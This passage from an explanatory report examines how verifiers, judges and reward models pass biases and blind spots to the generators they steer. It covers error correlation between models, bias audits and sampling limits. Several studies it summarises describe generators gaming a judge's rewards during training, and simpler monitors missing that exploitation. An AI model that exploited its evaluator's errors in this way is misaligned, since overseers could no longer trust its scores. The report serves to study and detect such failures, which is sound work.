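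Verifiers accepted most correct answers from all generators, and slightly more from strong ones, but they caught far fewer of the strong generators' mistakes. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Detection fell in all three subjects and with nearly every verifier, including two that reason at length before answering.

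Strong generators' mistakes might simply come from harder problems. To limit this effect, Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that each sometimes got wrong. They also found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that verifiers caught.

Their explanation is that weak generators make easily visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong one may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there. Another language model checked the solutions for surface errors and found fewer in those by stronger generators. If this explanation is right, the verifier misses the same kinds of mistakes whichever generator it checks, but those kinds make up a larger share of a strong generator's mistakes.

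The table shows what the two rejection rates would mean if the verifier accepted 90% of correct answers from both generators. The generators' accuracies, 50% and 80%, are made up for the example.

| Out of 100 drafts | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 20 |
| Correct drafts accepted | 45 | 72 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 16 | 17 |
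| Accuracy of accepted drafts | 74% | 81% |

The stronger generator makes 30 fewer mistakes, but about as many get past the verifier. Its accepted answers are still more accurate than the weaker generator's, because the first factor in the formula is a quarter as large while the second is only 2.6 times as large. But the verifier raises the stronger generator's accuracy by only 1 percentage point, compared with 24 for the weaker one. If it caught the stronger generator's mistakes as reliably as the weaker one's, the stronger generator's accepted answers would be 92% accurate.

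The same thing happened when GPT-4o checked real answers. On mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was 10.3 points more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter version. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. Across whole subjects, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

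When the generator was strong, even GPT-4o as the verifier improved accuracy by at most about 10 points, and the weaker Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well. The two verifiers also performed similarly on very easy and very hard problems. A weak guide can therefore look like a good substitute for a strong one when neither helps much.

Checking each answer several times may not help either. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that a verifier can do very well on random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. Suppose 20% of wrong answers always pass and the other 80% have a 10% chance of passing each check. A single check lets through 28% of wrong answers, and requiring five passes still lets through 20%. If every wrong answer had the same 28% chance of passing each check, five checks would let through only about 0.2%.

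### Why weaker programmers seem to fool the tests more often

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker code generators produce false positives at higher rates, meaning that a larger share of their accepted programs are wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that are accepted, so the two findings can both be true of the same verifier. In the table, the share of wrong drafts that the verifier accepts rises from 32% to 83%, while the share of accepted drafts that are wrong falls from 26% to 19%.

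The share of accepted programs that are correct depends heavily on the generator's accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues estimate that the unit tests reject 75% of the wrong programs Llama 3.1 8B writes on HumanEval. The model writes a correct program about 56% of the time, so about 84% of programs accepted on the first attempt are correct. If a stronger model were right 90% of the time, but its mistakes were so subtle that the tests rejected only half of them, about 95% of its accepted programs would still be correct. The trend Stroebl and colleagues found therefore doesn't settle whether stronger models' bugs are harder to catch.

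The two kinds of verifier may also miss different errors. A unit test runs the program, so a persuasive explanation can't help a wrong program pass. A strong model's bugs could still go undetected if they affect only unusual inputs that the tests don't cover.

### When the guide makes the same mistakes

The fall from 68% to 17% may also be partly due to Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B coming from the same family, since they may make some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can make a verifier useless, but the family connection can't explain the whole pattern, which also appeared with verifiers from other families.

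Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A weaker verifier, which would get only 70 right, accepts the generator's answer when it matches its own. If the verifier gives the same wrong answers as the generator on those 20 questions and misses 10 others, it accepts 20 wrong answers and 70 correct ones. Accepted answers are then 78% accurate, slightly worse than the 80% without a verifier. If the verifier's 30 mistakes all fall on questions the generator got right, it accepts 50 correct answers and no wrong ones. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but it helps only when its mistakes differ from the generator's.

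On some hard reasoning problems, verifiers did worse than random guessing. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the same process, in which the verifier solves the problem itself and compares answers. If there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own.

A verifier shares the most mistakes with a generator when both are the same model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then had each check answers from all six without being told which model wrote them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the other models' wrong answers, even after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easily each generator's mistakes passed. Possible reasons include shared blind spots and a preference for a familiar style.

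### Measuring how similar two models' errors are

Counting how often two models agree isn't enough to measure shared mistakes, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

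Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more than expected by chance.

For example, suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If both are right on 70% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 10%, they agree on 80%, and their similarity is about 0.42.

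Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. The judges graded without an answer key. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions were used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. But a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy, and it tended to be higher for smaller judges.

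In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, at 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Similarity also matters when a weak model labels training data. Goel and colleagues trained three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four teachers of 1 to 3 billion, pairing each student with each teacher on 15 language tasks. Students gained less when they were more similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85. Differences in accuracy between teacher and student explain some of this, and controlling for them weakens the correlation to −0.35. The earlier theory concerned which of a teacher's errors a student filters out. If the student already makes the same error as its teacher, the teacher's labels won't correct it.

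On average, the students were 75.1% accurate before training and 82.5% after it, while their teachers were 79.2% accurate. Students trained on correct labels reached 86.3%. Goel and colleagues used those students to separate two effects:

| Questions | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|
| Teacher wrong, student trained on correct labels right | 71.9% |
| Teacher right, student trained on correct labels wrong | 42.2% |

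In the first row, the student was wrong on about 28% of the questions. This is a rough estimate of how often it picked up a teacher's mistake that training on correct labels would have avoided. The second row suggests that students also learned things from their teachers that they hadn't learned from correct labels, although some of those answers may be lucky guesses.

These are correlations. Proving that similarity is the cause would require making a model less similar to its guide without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues consider how to do that an open problem.

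### Are capable models' mistakes becoming more alike?

Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that another analysis, of more than 350 models, also found more strongly correlated errors among larger, more accurate models. In that analysis, when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

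Both studies rely largely on multiple-choice questions, and the pattern may be weaker when models judge longer work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking work against lists of requirements. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

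These low figures don't rule out shared blind spots, because they aren't adjusted for chance. If two verifiers each made mistakes independently on 15% of cases, both would be wrong on only about 8% of the cases that either got wrong.

The trend also comes from comparing models of similar ability, so it isn't direct evidence about a weak guide paired with a strong generator. Such a pair may share fewer mistakes than two strong models do. Replacing the weak guide with one as capable as the generator could therefore reduce the guide's errors but increase the blind spots the two models share.

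### Training larger generators against the same guide

The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger generator exploits a guide's errors more. One might expect it to, because training on the guide's rewards gives a generator many chances to find them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the medical experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers didn't meet. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed, and the main generator was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. A credit counted as wrong only if three stronger judges all rejected it.

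Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the experiment with generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, about 39% of new credits were wrong at first, and the share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. By this measure, the larger generators neither resisted the judge's errors better nor exploited them more. But the measure is a share of accepted criteria, like Stroebl and colleagues' measure, so the two opposing effects could have cancelled out.

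Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that the outcome can depend on how the guide was trained. They used a 4-billion-parameter judge's preferences to train Qwen3 generators with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories. One version of the judge gave only a verdict, while another reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for, rated the generators' stories.

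With the judge that reasoned before giving a verdict, the two smallest generators were still close to their best ratings when training ended at about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter generator peaked around step 320. The largest generator reached the highest peak, around step 130, and then declined. This fits the idea that a stronger generator finds a guide's weaknesses sooner, although the ratings alone can't confirm it. With the judge that gave only a verdict, larger generators achieved higher ratings.

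The judge that reasoned first had been more accurate on a fixed set of stories, so accuracy on such a test poorly predicted how well it would work in training. The comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the decline, because the two judges had also been trained differently. The 32-billion-parameter judge also gave only verdicts and may have shared some preferences with the smaller verdict-only judge. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare stories from two of the 4-billion-parameter settings, it preferred the story from the setting with the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

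Stories could also get high ratings while losing variety. When the generator and the verdict-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the generator's peak began with the same line.

Other results also differ on whether stronger generators exploit more of the guide's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the larger generator peaked at about the same KL divergence as the smaller one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites experiments in which more capable models widened the gap between the reward and what the developers wanted. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one test environment, models visibly exploited the reward only above a certain size, once they also showed measurable signs of having learned how the evaluator works. A trial with a small generator could therefore miss an error that a larger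 one would exploit.

### What happens to a particular bias

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, overall quality or the total number of wrong verdicts, so they don't show whether a stronger generator picks up more or less of a particular bias, such as a preference for long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the judges' wrong credits by type. The largest group, 36%, were cases where a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. But this breakdown covers only the 7-billion-parameter generator.

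No known 2026 experiment keeps the guide fixed, varies the generator's strength and measures a named bias. The closest is Liu and colleagues' test of BiasReducer, in which the same reward model guided two generators. In best-of-N, editing the guide reduced verbosity less for Qwen3-4B than for Llama-3.2-3B. This suggests that Qwen, whose answers also got higher quality ratings, had inherited less of the bias. When the generators were instead trained on the guide's rewards, the edit made about the same difference to both.

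Two generators from different families can't establish a trend. Llama's drafts may have varied more in length, which would have given the guide's preference a larger effect. A better test would steer several sizes of generator from one family with the original and edited guides, at the same optimisation pressure, and compare how much the edit changes the share of verbose answers at each size.

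## How can inherited bias be detected?

Developers can test their own systems for inherited bias by steering the same generator with the original guide and with an edited copy, as the BiasReducer experiments did. Suppose a developer suspects that a small reward model favours answers that end with an offer of more help, such as "Let me know if you have any questions". The developer first checks whether the reward model has this preference. If it does, the developer steers the generator with the original reward model and with a copy edited to remove the preference, then compares how many answers end with such an offer.

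### Auditing the guide

An audit gives the guide pairs of answers that are as alike as possible except for one feature. This is easy for closing offers. The developer takes a few hundred answers, adds the offer where it is missing, deletes it where it is present, and compares the scores before and after. Doing both helps because editing can make a text slightly worse, which would understate the preference when the offer is added and overstate it when the offer is deleted.

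Matching is harder when the feature runs through the whole text. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) audited 17 reward models, with about 2 to 20 billion parameters, for bias against African American Language. They used fixed rules to rewrite 1,843 prompts, along with a better and a worse answer to each, in grammar and spellings typical of the dialect. On the rewritten texts, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 also gave the rewritten answers lower scores than the originals, even when the prompt was in African American Language too.

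The results were different for 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Six reward models favoured the version in mainstream English, nine favoured the one in African American Language, and two had no clear preference. The rule-based rewrites may have scored lower because they were awkward. Students who spoke the dialect had rated the naturalness of similar rewrites at only 3 out of 5. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models don't usually score, so this comparison is not conclusive either.

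An audit can also measure whether a preference is strong enough to override quality. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model on answers from a legal advice forum, using readers' votes as the preference. They then showed it the same answer twice, once with "I am a woman." at the front. The reward model preferred that version in 98.8% of cases. Without the added sentence, it agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time. Adding the sentence to the answer with less support lowered agreement to 61%, and adding it to the preferred answer raised agreement to 88%.

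The direction of a bias is hard to guess. Reward models trained on forum data gave higher scores to answers that began "I am black." than to those that began "I am white." Models trained on a set of machine-written answers tended to do the reverse, and often scored answers highest when they had no such sentence. The underlying language models had different preferences before this training, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that the biases came mainly from the preference data.

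Length bias can also run in either direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models with at most 8 billion parameters. For each school mathematics question in a set, they wrote a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct one of similar length, and a padded correct one of nearly 480 words. An unbiased reward model would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. An older reward model did so more often when it was padded. Several newer ones did so less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected when selecting training data to remove the preference for length. Correcting these newer models for a preference for long answers would have made their bias worse.

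Fein and colleagues found other biases in all five reward models. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by about 23% on average. The models also preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24% to 63% of cases, counting only questions that each model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. Scores also tended to rise or fall with how typical a text was of particular language models. These correlations were usually around 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

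An audit can reveal preferences in the guide that barely affect the outputs. A generator almost never opens its legal advice with "I am a woman.", so even an overwhelming preference about that opening would have almost no effect. Length does vary between drafts, but Fein and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with the score among drafts for the same prompt. With 64 drafts per prompt, the correlation averaged about 0.1 in either direction. Editing the reward models to remove the length preference reduced the correlation to 0.04. On mathematics questions, where the correlation was weaker, the edit raised best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues did not test whether a generator trained on these reward models' scores would learn any of the biases.

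### Comparing four sets of outputs

To find out what reaches the outputs, the developer gives the same prompts to four systems, or arms:

- the generator without a guide
- the generator with the actual guide
- the generator with a corrected guide, which is the same guide without the suspected preference
- the generator with an unrelated guide, which has a different base model and training data, is about as accurate, and showed no such preference in the audit

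There are several ways to make the corrected guide. BiasReducer edits the reward model's final weights. Fein and colleagues average the reward model's internal representations of padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and remove the component along the resulting direction. Kumar and colleagues retrain the reward model on extra copies of its data with identity sentences added to the answers at random, so that the sentences no longer predict which answer people preferred. Such a sentence was then much less likely to override quality in the reward model's scores, and the model was about as accurate as before. But it now clearly favored answers without such a sentence, so the retraining had changed more than the error it was meant to fix. Running the audit again on the corrected guide would catch such side effects.

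For some biases there may be no good corrected guide. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference for agreeing with users, the reward models also became less likely to agree with users who were right, or got worse in some other way.

Suppose 10% of the generator's drafts end with an offer of help, and the guide picks from four drafts. The table shows the share of delivered answers that end with one in two extreme cases.

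| Explanation | No guide | Actual guide | Corrected guide | Unrelated guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guide always prefers drafts with an offer | 10% | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| Drafts with an offer are always better in other ways | 10% | 34% | 34% | 34% |

The generator has inherited a bias only in the first case. A developer who ran only the arms with no guide and with the actual guide couldn't tell the cases apart, because each arm looks the same in both cases.

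The unrelated guide is a check on the correction. If the edit damaged the guide's judgement in general, its choices would be more random, and the share of closing offers would fall towards 10% even in the second case. The unrelated guide would still produce 34%, and the mismatch would show that something was wrong.

If the guide has a blind spot, the corrected guide lowers the share of faulty answers, while the actual guide leaves it unchanged.

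The developer then repeats the comparison at several levels of optimisation pressure. If the guide always prefers a closing offer, the share of answers with one should rise with the number of drafts, as invented references did in the earlier example, while it stays at 10% with the corrected guide. A gap that widens steadily with pressure is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer can generate 16 drafts per prompt once and let each guide choose from the first two, the first four and so on. Including small numbers of drafts is important because most of the effect may already be present at 16, as it perhaps was in the BiasReducer tests.

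### How many outputs the test needs

Small biases need large samples. If the true share is p₁ in one arm and p₂ in another, the number of outputs needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the arms don't really differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when they do. For a rise from 10% to 13%,

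n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.113) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

Detecting a rise to 20% would take only about 200 outputs per arm, while detecting a rise to 11% would take nearly 15,000. Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts to evaluate their trained generators. With 100 outputs per arm, the test would reliably detect only a rise to about 25% or more.

The 1,770 outputs should each come from a different prompt, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If such answers have a correlation of 0.3, ten answers to each of 177 prompts give only about as much information as 480 independent answers.

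In best-of-N, the developer can use far fewer prompts by letting both guides choose from the same drafts. Suppose that on 4% of prompts only the actual guide's choice has a closing offer, and on 1% only the corrected guide's choice does. The difference is again 3 points, but about 430 prompts are enough to detect it because the other 95% of prompts add nothing to the difference.

Testing many features requires more outputs. A developer who tests 20 features at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the guide has no bias. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 fixes this but raises the required sample from 1,770 to about 3,370 outputs per arm.

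### An evaluator that shares the guide's bias

A simple program can count closing offers, but the developer usually needs another model to evaluate flattery or the quality of an image. If that model has the same bias as the guide, the results can be misleading.

In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of evaluator matters. They used several guides to pick the best of many images from Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter generator, and graded the results with three automatic scorers. When the same scorer guided and graded, the score rose over the unguided images by 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. When general-purpose vision-language models guided, the gains were between 6% and 14% on all three scorers. The 270% is partly due to ImageReward's low starting score. But the paper also shows images that a scorer selected and scored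 highly even though they clearly don't match the prompt.

Some of this inflation can occur without bias. Suppose 16 images are equally good and a scorer's errors are random. The scorer will pick the image with the largest upward error, which on average scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the rest. Grading the system with the same scores would make it seem much better, but a second scorer with independent errors would show no improvement.

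Systematic errors are more of a problem, because a second scorer can share them. If the evaluator is also biased toward closing offers, it will score answers with them higher, and the developer may conclude that those answers are better. The first case in the table would then look like the second.

Even an evaluator with only random errors makes a bias harder to detect. Suppose an evaluator recognises flattery 90% of the time and wrongly reports it in 20% of other answers. A true rise in flattery from 10% to 13% then appears as a rise from 27% to 29.1%. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0.7 here. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 7,200 outputs per arm instead of 1,770.

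### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using a panel of judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

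k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. (The same formula turned 1,770 related outputs into 480.) The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

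Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The errors of two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. The best reliable method closed only 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

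Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. The nine judges were also worth only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two answers, which is closer to what a guide does. The best single judge scored 95.5% there, compared with 92.7% for the panel.

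If nine model judges report that steering has not increased flattery, a developer should therefore treat their agreement as roughly two independent opinions. Having people check a random sample from each arm would add more information than a tenth model. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth about four to six independent judges on these tasks.

### Features that come with quality

In the second case in the table, a feature spreads because it accompanies good answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that this effect can be large, even with guides that disfavor the feature. The researchers trained a generator, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with a mixture of good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the generator's drafts by quality, and a reward model learned from the rankings. When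 this reward model chose among 16 drafts, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 20% to 60%.

When two answers were similar except that only one mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79% of the time, so it wasn't biased towards the word. But among the generator's drafts, the better answers nearly always contained the word, and a ranking doesn't record why one answer was placed above another. The reward model learned to reward the word itself. When answers were otherwise similar, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time.

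Hahm and colleagues then replaced it with four reward models built by other researchers. In the audit, all four favoured answers without "AI". The word still became more common as the number of drafts grew, because the reward models were picking the better answers. A comparison with the unsteered generator would therefore have wrongly suggested that the guides were biased towards the word. None of the increase was inherited bias, since the audit had correctly shown that the guides had no preference for it.

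When Hahm and colleagues retrained the generator so that answers with and without the word were about equally good, the increase disappeared. A slight difference in quality was enough to bring it back, and the share of answers with the word rose from 11% to 33% over 16 drafts. Before steering, a developer can check for such a difference by asking people to rate unsteered drafts with and without the feature.

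The reward model's preference for the word "AI", which came from a quirk of one generator, could also be passed on to other generators. Hahm and colleagues used the same rankings to train reward models for two ordinary generators, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and then trained the generators on the rewards. Mentions of "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. Quality alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, because mentions had fallen slightly when one of the outside reward models chose among drafts and the number of drafts grew from 4 to 16.

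Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem without knowing the feature in advance. Their method samples 512 answers to a prompt and checks whether the high-scoring and low-scoring ones form separate clusters in a language model's internal representations. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered generator and only 2 for an ordinary one. But it was poor at identifying prompts that contained the trigger, with a false-positive rate of 56%.

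### What agreement cannot reveal without correct answers

When a guide labels training data, we can't in general judge its effect from the labels alone, by checking how often several teachers agree with one another or with their students. Li and Cai prove that this holds even with unlimited unlabelled data.

In their example, three independent coin flips, u, z and v, describe each question, and each is either +1 or −1. The correct answer is a number. Two teachers give the labels

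teacher 1: 2u + z + v

teacher 2: −2u + z − v

The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from teacher 1 and −2u + z from teacher 2. The correct answer is u/2 + v in possible world A and −(u/2 + v) in possible world B. Because the coins are independent, the average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients left after subtracting the correct answer. Subtracting it from teacher 1's answer in world A leaves 1.5u + z, so teacher 1's error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25.

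| | Error in world A | Error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The student of teacher 1 is worse than its teacher by 1 in world A and better by 3 in world B. But the questions, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical in both worlds, so every measure of agreement is too. For example, the misfit between teacher 1 and its student is 1 in both. The misfit doesn't equal the student's gain here because the student can't represent v.

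The best mixture of the two teachers also differs, with teacher 1 weighted 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. Without correct answers, the safest choice is to weight the teachers equally, which gives the student an error of 2.25 in either world, compared with 2 for the best mixture.

Comparing teachers' labels can show how their errors differ, but not an error they all share, because adding any amount to the correct score and subtracting it from every teacher's error leaves the labels unchanged. If every teacher overrates long answers by one point, this causes no disagreement between them, and no analysis of their labels will expose it.

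A few correct answers can make up for a lot of missing information. In the example, one is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the correct answer is never zero and has the opposite sign in the other world. More generally, Li and Cai show that the number of correct answers needed to choose a good mixture depends on how many independent ways the resulting students can differ, not on the student's size. There are at most one fewer of these ways than there are teachers. If the supposedly correct answers contain errors, more of them are needed.

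Counting closing offers in the four-arm test doesn't require correct answers, but checking for blind spots does, because someone has to know which references are invented. Judging whether answers with closing offers are better also requires them.

### Finding the onset in training logs

The four-arm test also requires the developer to suspect a particular feature. When a model is trained on rewards, the developer may find one in the training logs. The CHERRL experiments provide a way to check whether this works. Their judge gave a bonus for a planted preference, so the researchers knew what the generator had learned to exploit and roughly when.

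Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing data, to read the logs. It could see the prompts, the rubrics, the generator's answers and the total score at each step, but not how much of the score came from the bonus. It typically compared early and late answers and guessed what had changed. It then measured how common that feature was at several points and searched more closely around the rise. The table shows the results with the better of two underlying models. The range covers the onsets that Wang and colleagues got by varying the thresholds in their definition.

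| Dataset and planted preference | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, rigid format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| HealthBench, warm closings | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

The estimates were off by 120 steps in total, but most of that error came from the rigid format, which spread gradually and had no sharp onset. Only two estimates fell outside the range, by 11 steps in total. General-purpose coding agents also noticed the exploitation in all six runs, but their estimates were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.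 Showing them the scores didn't help.

Detection seems to depend on comparing answers over time, because a warm closing looks harmless in any single answer. Comparing only the beginning with the end isn't enough. A development version of the agent did that in one run and put the onset at step 631, when the feature was already obvious, instead of step 116. Wang and colleagues recommend that people who check logs by hand also look for a feature that is rare at first, rises sharply and then stays common among high-scoring answers.

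The agent was better at detecting when something had changed than at identifying what had changed. In the run that rewarded warm closings, it attributed the change to padding with commentary. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, it attributed the change to length, although its evidence included the phrase "feel free". A developer who relied on that diagnosis would have corrected the guide for the wrong bias. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without any.

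Even a correct alarm doesn't prove that the guide is biased, because a feature that tends to accompany good answers would spread through the high-scoring ones in much the same way. To test for bias, the developer could resume training from a copy of the generator saved before the feature began to spread, once with the actual guide and once with a corrected one, and check whether the feature spreads in both runs.

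## How can inherited bias be bounded?

A four-arm test can only confirm a bias that someone already suspects, and an edit like BiasReducer's only removes biases that someone has named. The way a system uses the guide's scores can also limit biases that nobody has thought of, even if the developer knows nothing about the guide.

### Limiting how much steering can raise a probability

If steering never makes any output more than C times as probable as it was without a guide, then no fault can become more than C times as common, because a fault is a set of outputs and its probability is the sum of theirs.

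In best-of-N, C equals N because the system can deliver only an answer that appears among the N drafts, and an answer is at most N times as likely to appear among N drafts as in a single draft. The formula N·u^(N−1), which also appears in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the same limit because u never exceeds 1.

If the system keeps drawing answers until a verifier accepts one, C is 1 divided by the share of answers the verifier accepts. The earlier verifier accepted 55 of 100 answers, so C was about 1.8. Skipped cases made up 10% of the drafts, so they could make up at most 18% of accepted answers, and they made up about 15%. A very strict verifier can push C past any limit the developer has set. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore propose a sampler that stays within the limit by sometimes delivering an answer the verifier rejected.

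*New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an early method with a built-in limit, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks some ordinary distribution of actions by score, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the highest-scoring action. If it picks from the top 10%, no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as in the ordinary distribution, so its expected harm is at most 10 times as high, whatever harms the score leaves out. Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and their safety depends heavily on the choice of ordinary distribution.

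*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) arrives at essentially the same rule for language models. The system draws N drafts and delivers a random one from the top N/M, which keeps C at or below M however large N is. In the earlier example, the guide gives its top score to a misleading phrase found in 1% of drafts, all of them wrong. With 256 drafts, best-of-N was only 8% accurate. A random pick from the top 16 would be about 84% accurate, because on average only 2.6 of those 16 contain the phrase. With 10,000 drafts and a random pick from the top 625, accuracy would still be 84%.

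### From an audit of unsteered outputs to a limit on steered ones

Suppose a reviewer reads 300 unsteered outputs, each for a different prompt, and finds no invented references. If 1% of outputs had one, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If so, best-of-16 sampling can raise the rate to at most 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%.

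This limit holds for any guide, even if the fault occurs mostly on a few kinds of prompt. It also limits inherited bias to 15 percentage points, since a guide can't cause more faulty outputs than there are.

If the reviewer had found three invented references, the rate could be as high as 2.6%, and the limit for best-of-16 would be about 34%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 4,800 unsteered outputs with no invented references. Finding none in 300 steered outputs would establish the same 1% limit, but only for that guide and that number of drafts, whereas the audit of unsteered outputs remains valid when the developer replaces the guide.

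The 95% applies to one fault chosen in advance. To cover 20 faults at once, the reviewer would need about 600 outputs free of all of them. The reviewer also has to recognise the fault, so the audit would miss a blind spot that people share with the guide.

### How far the guide's score can mislead

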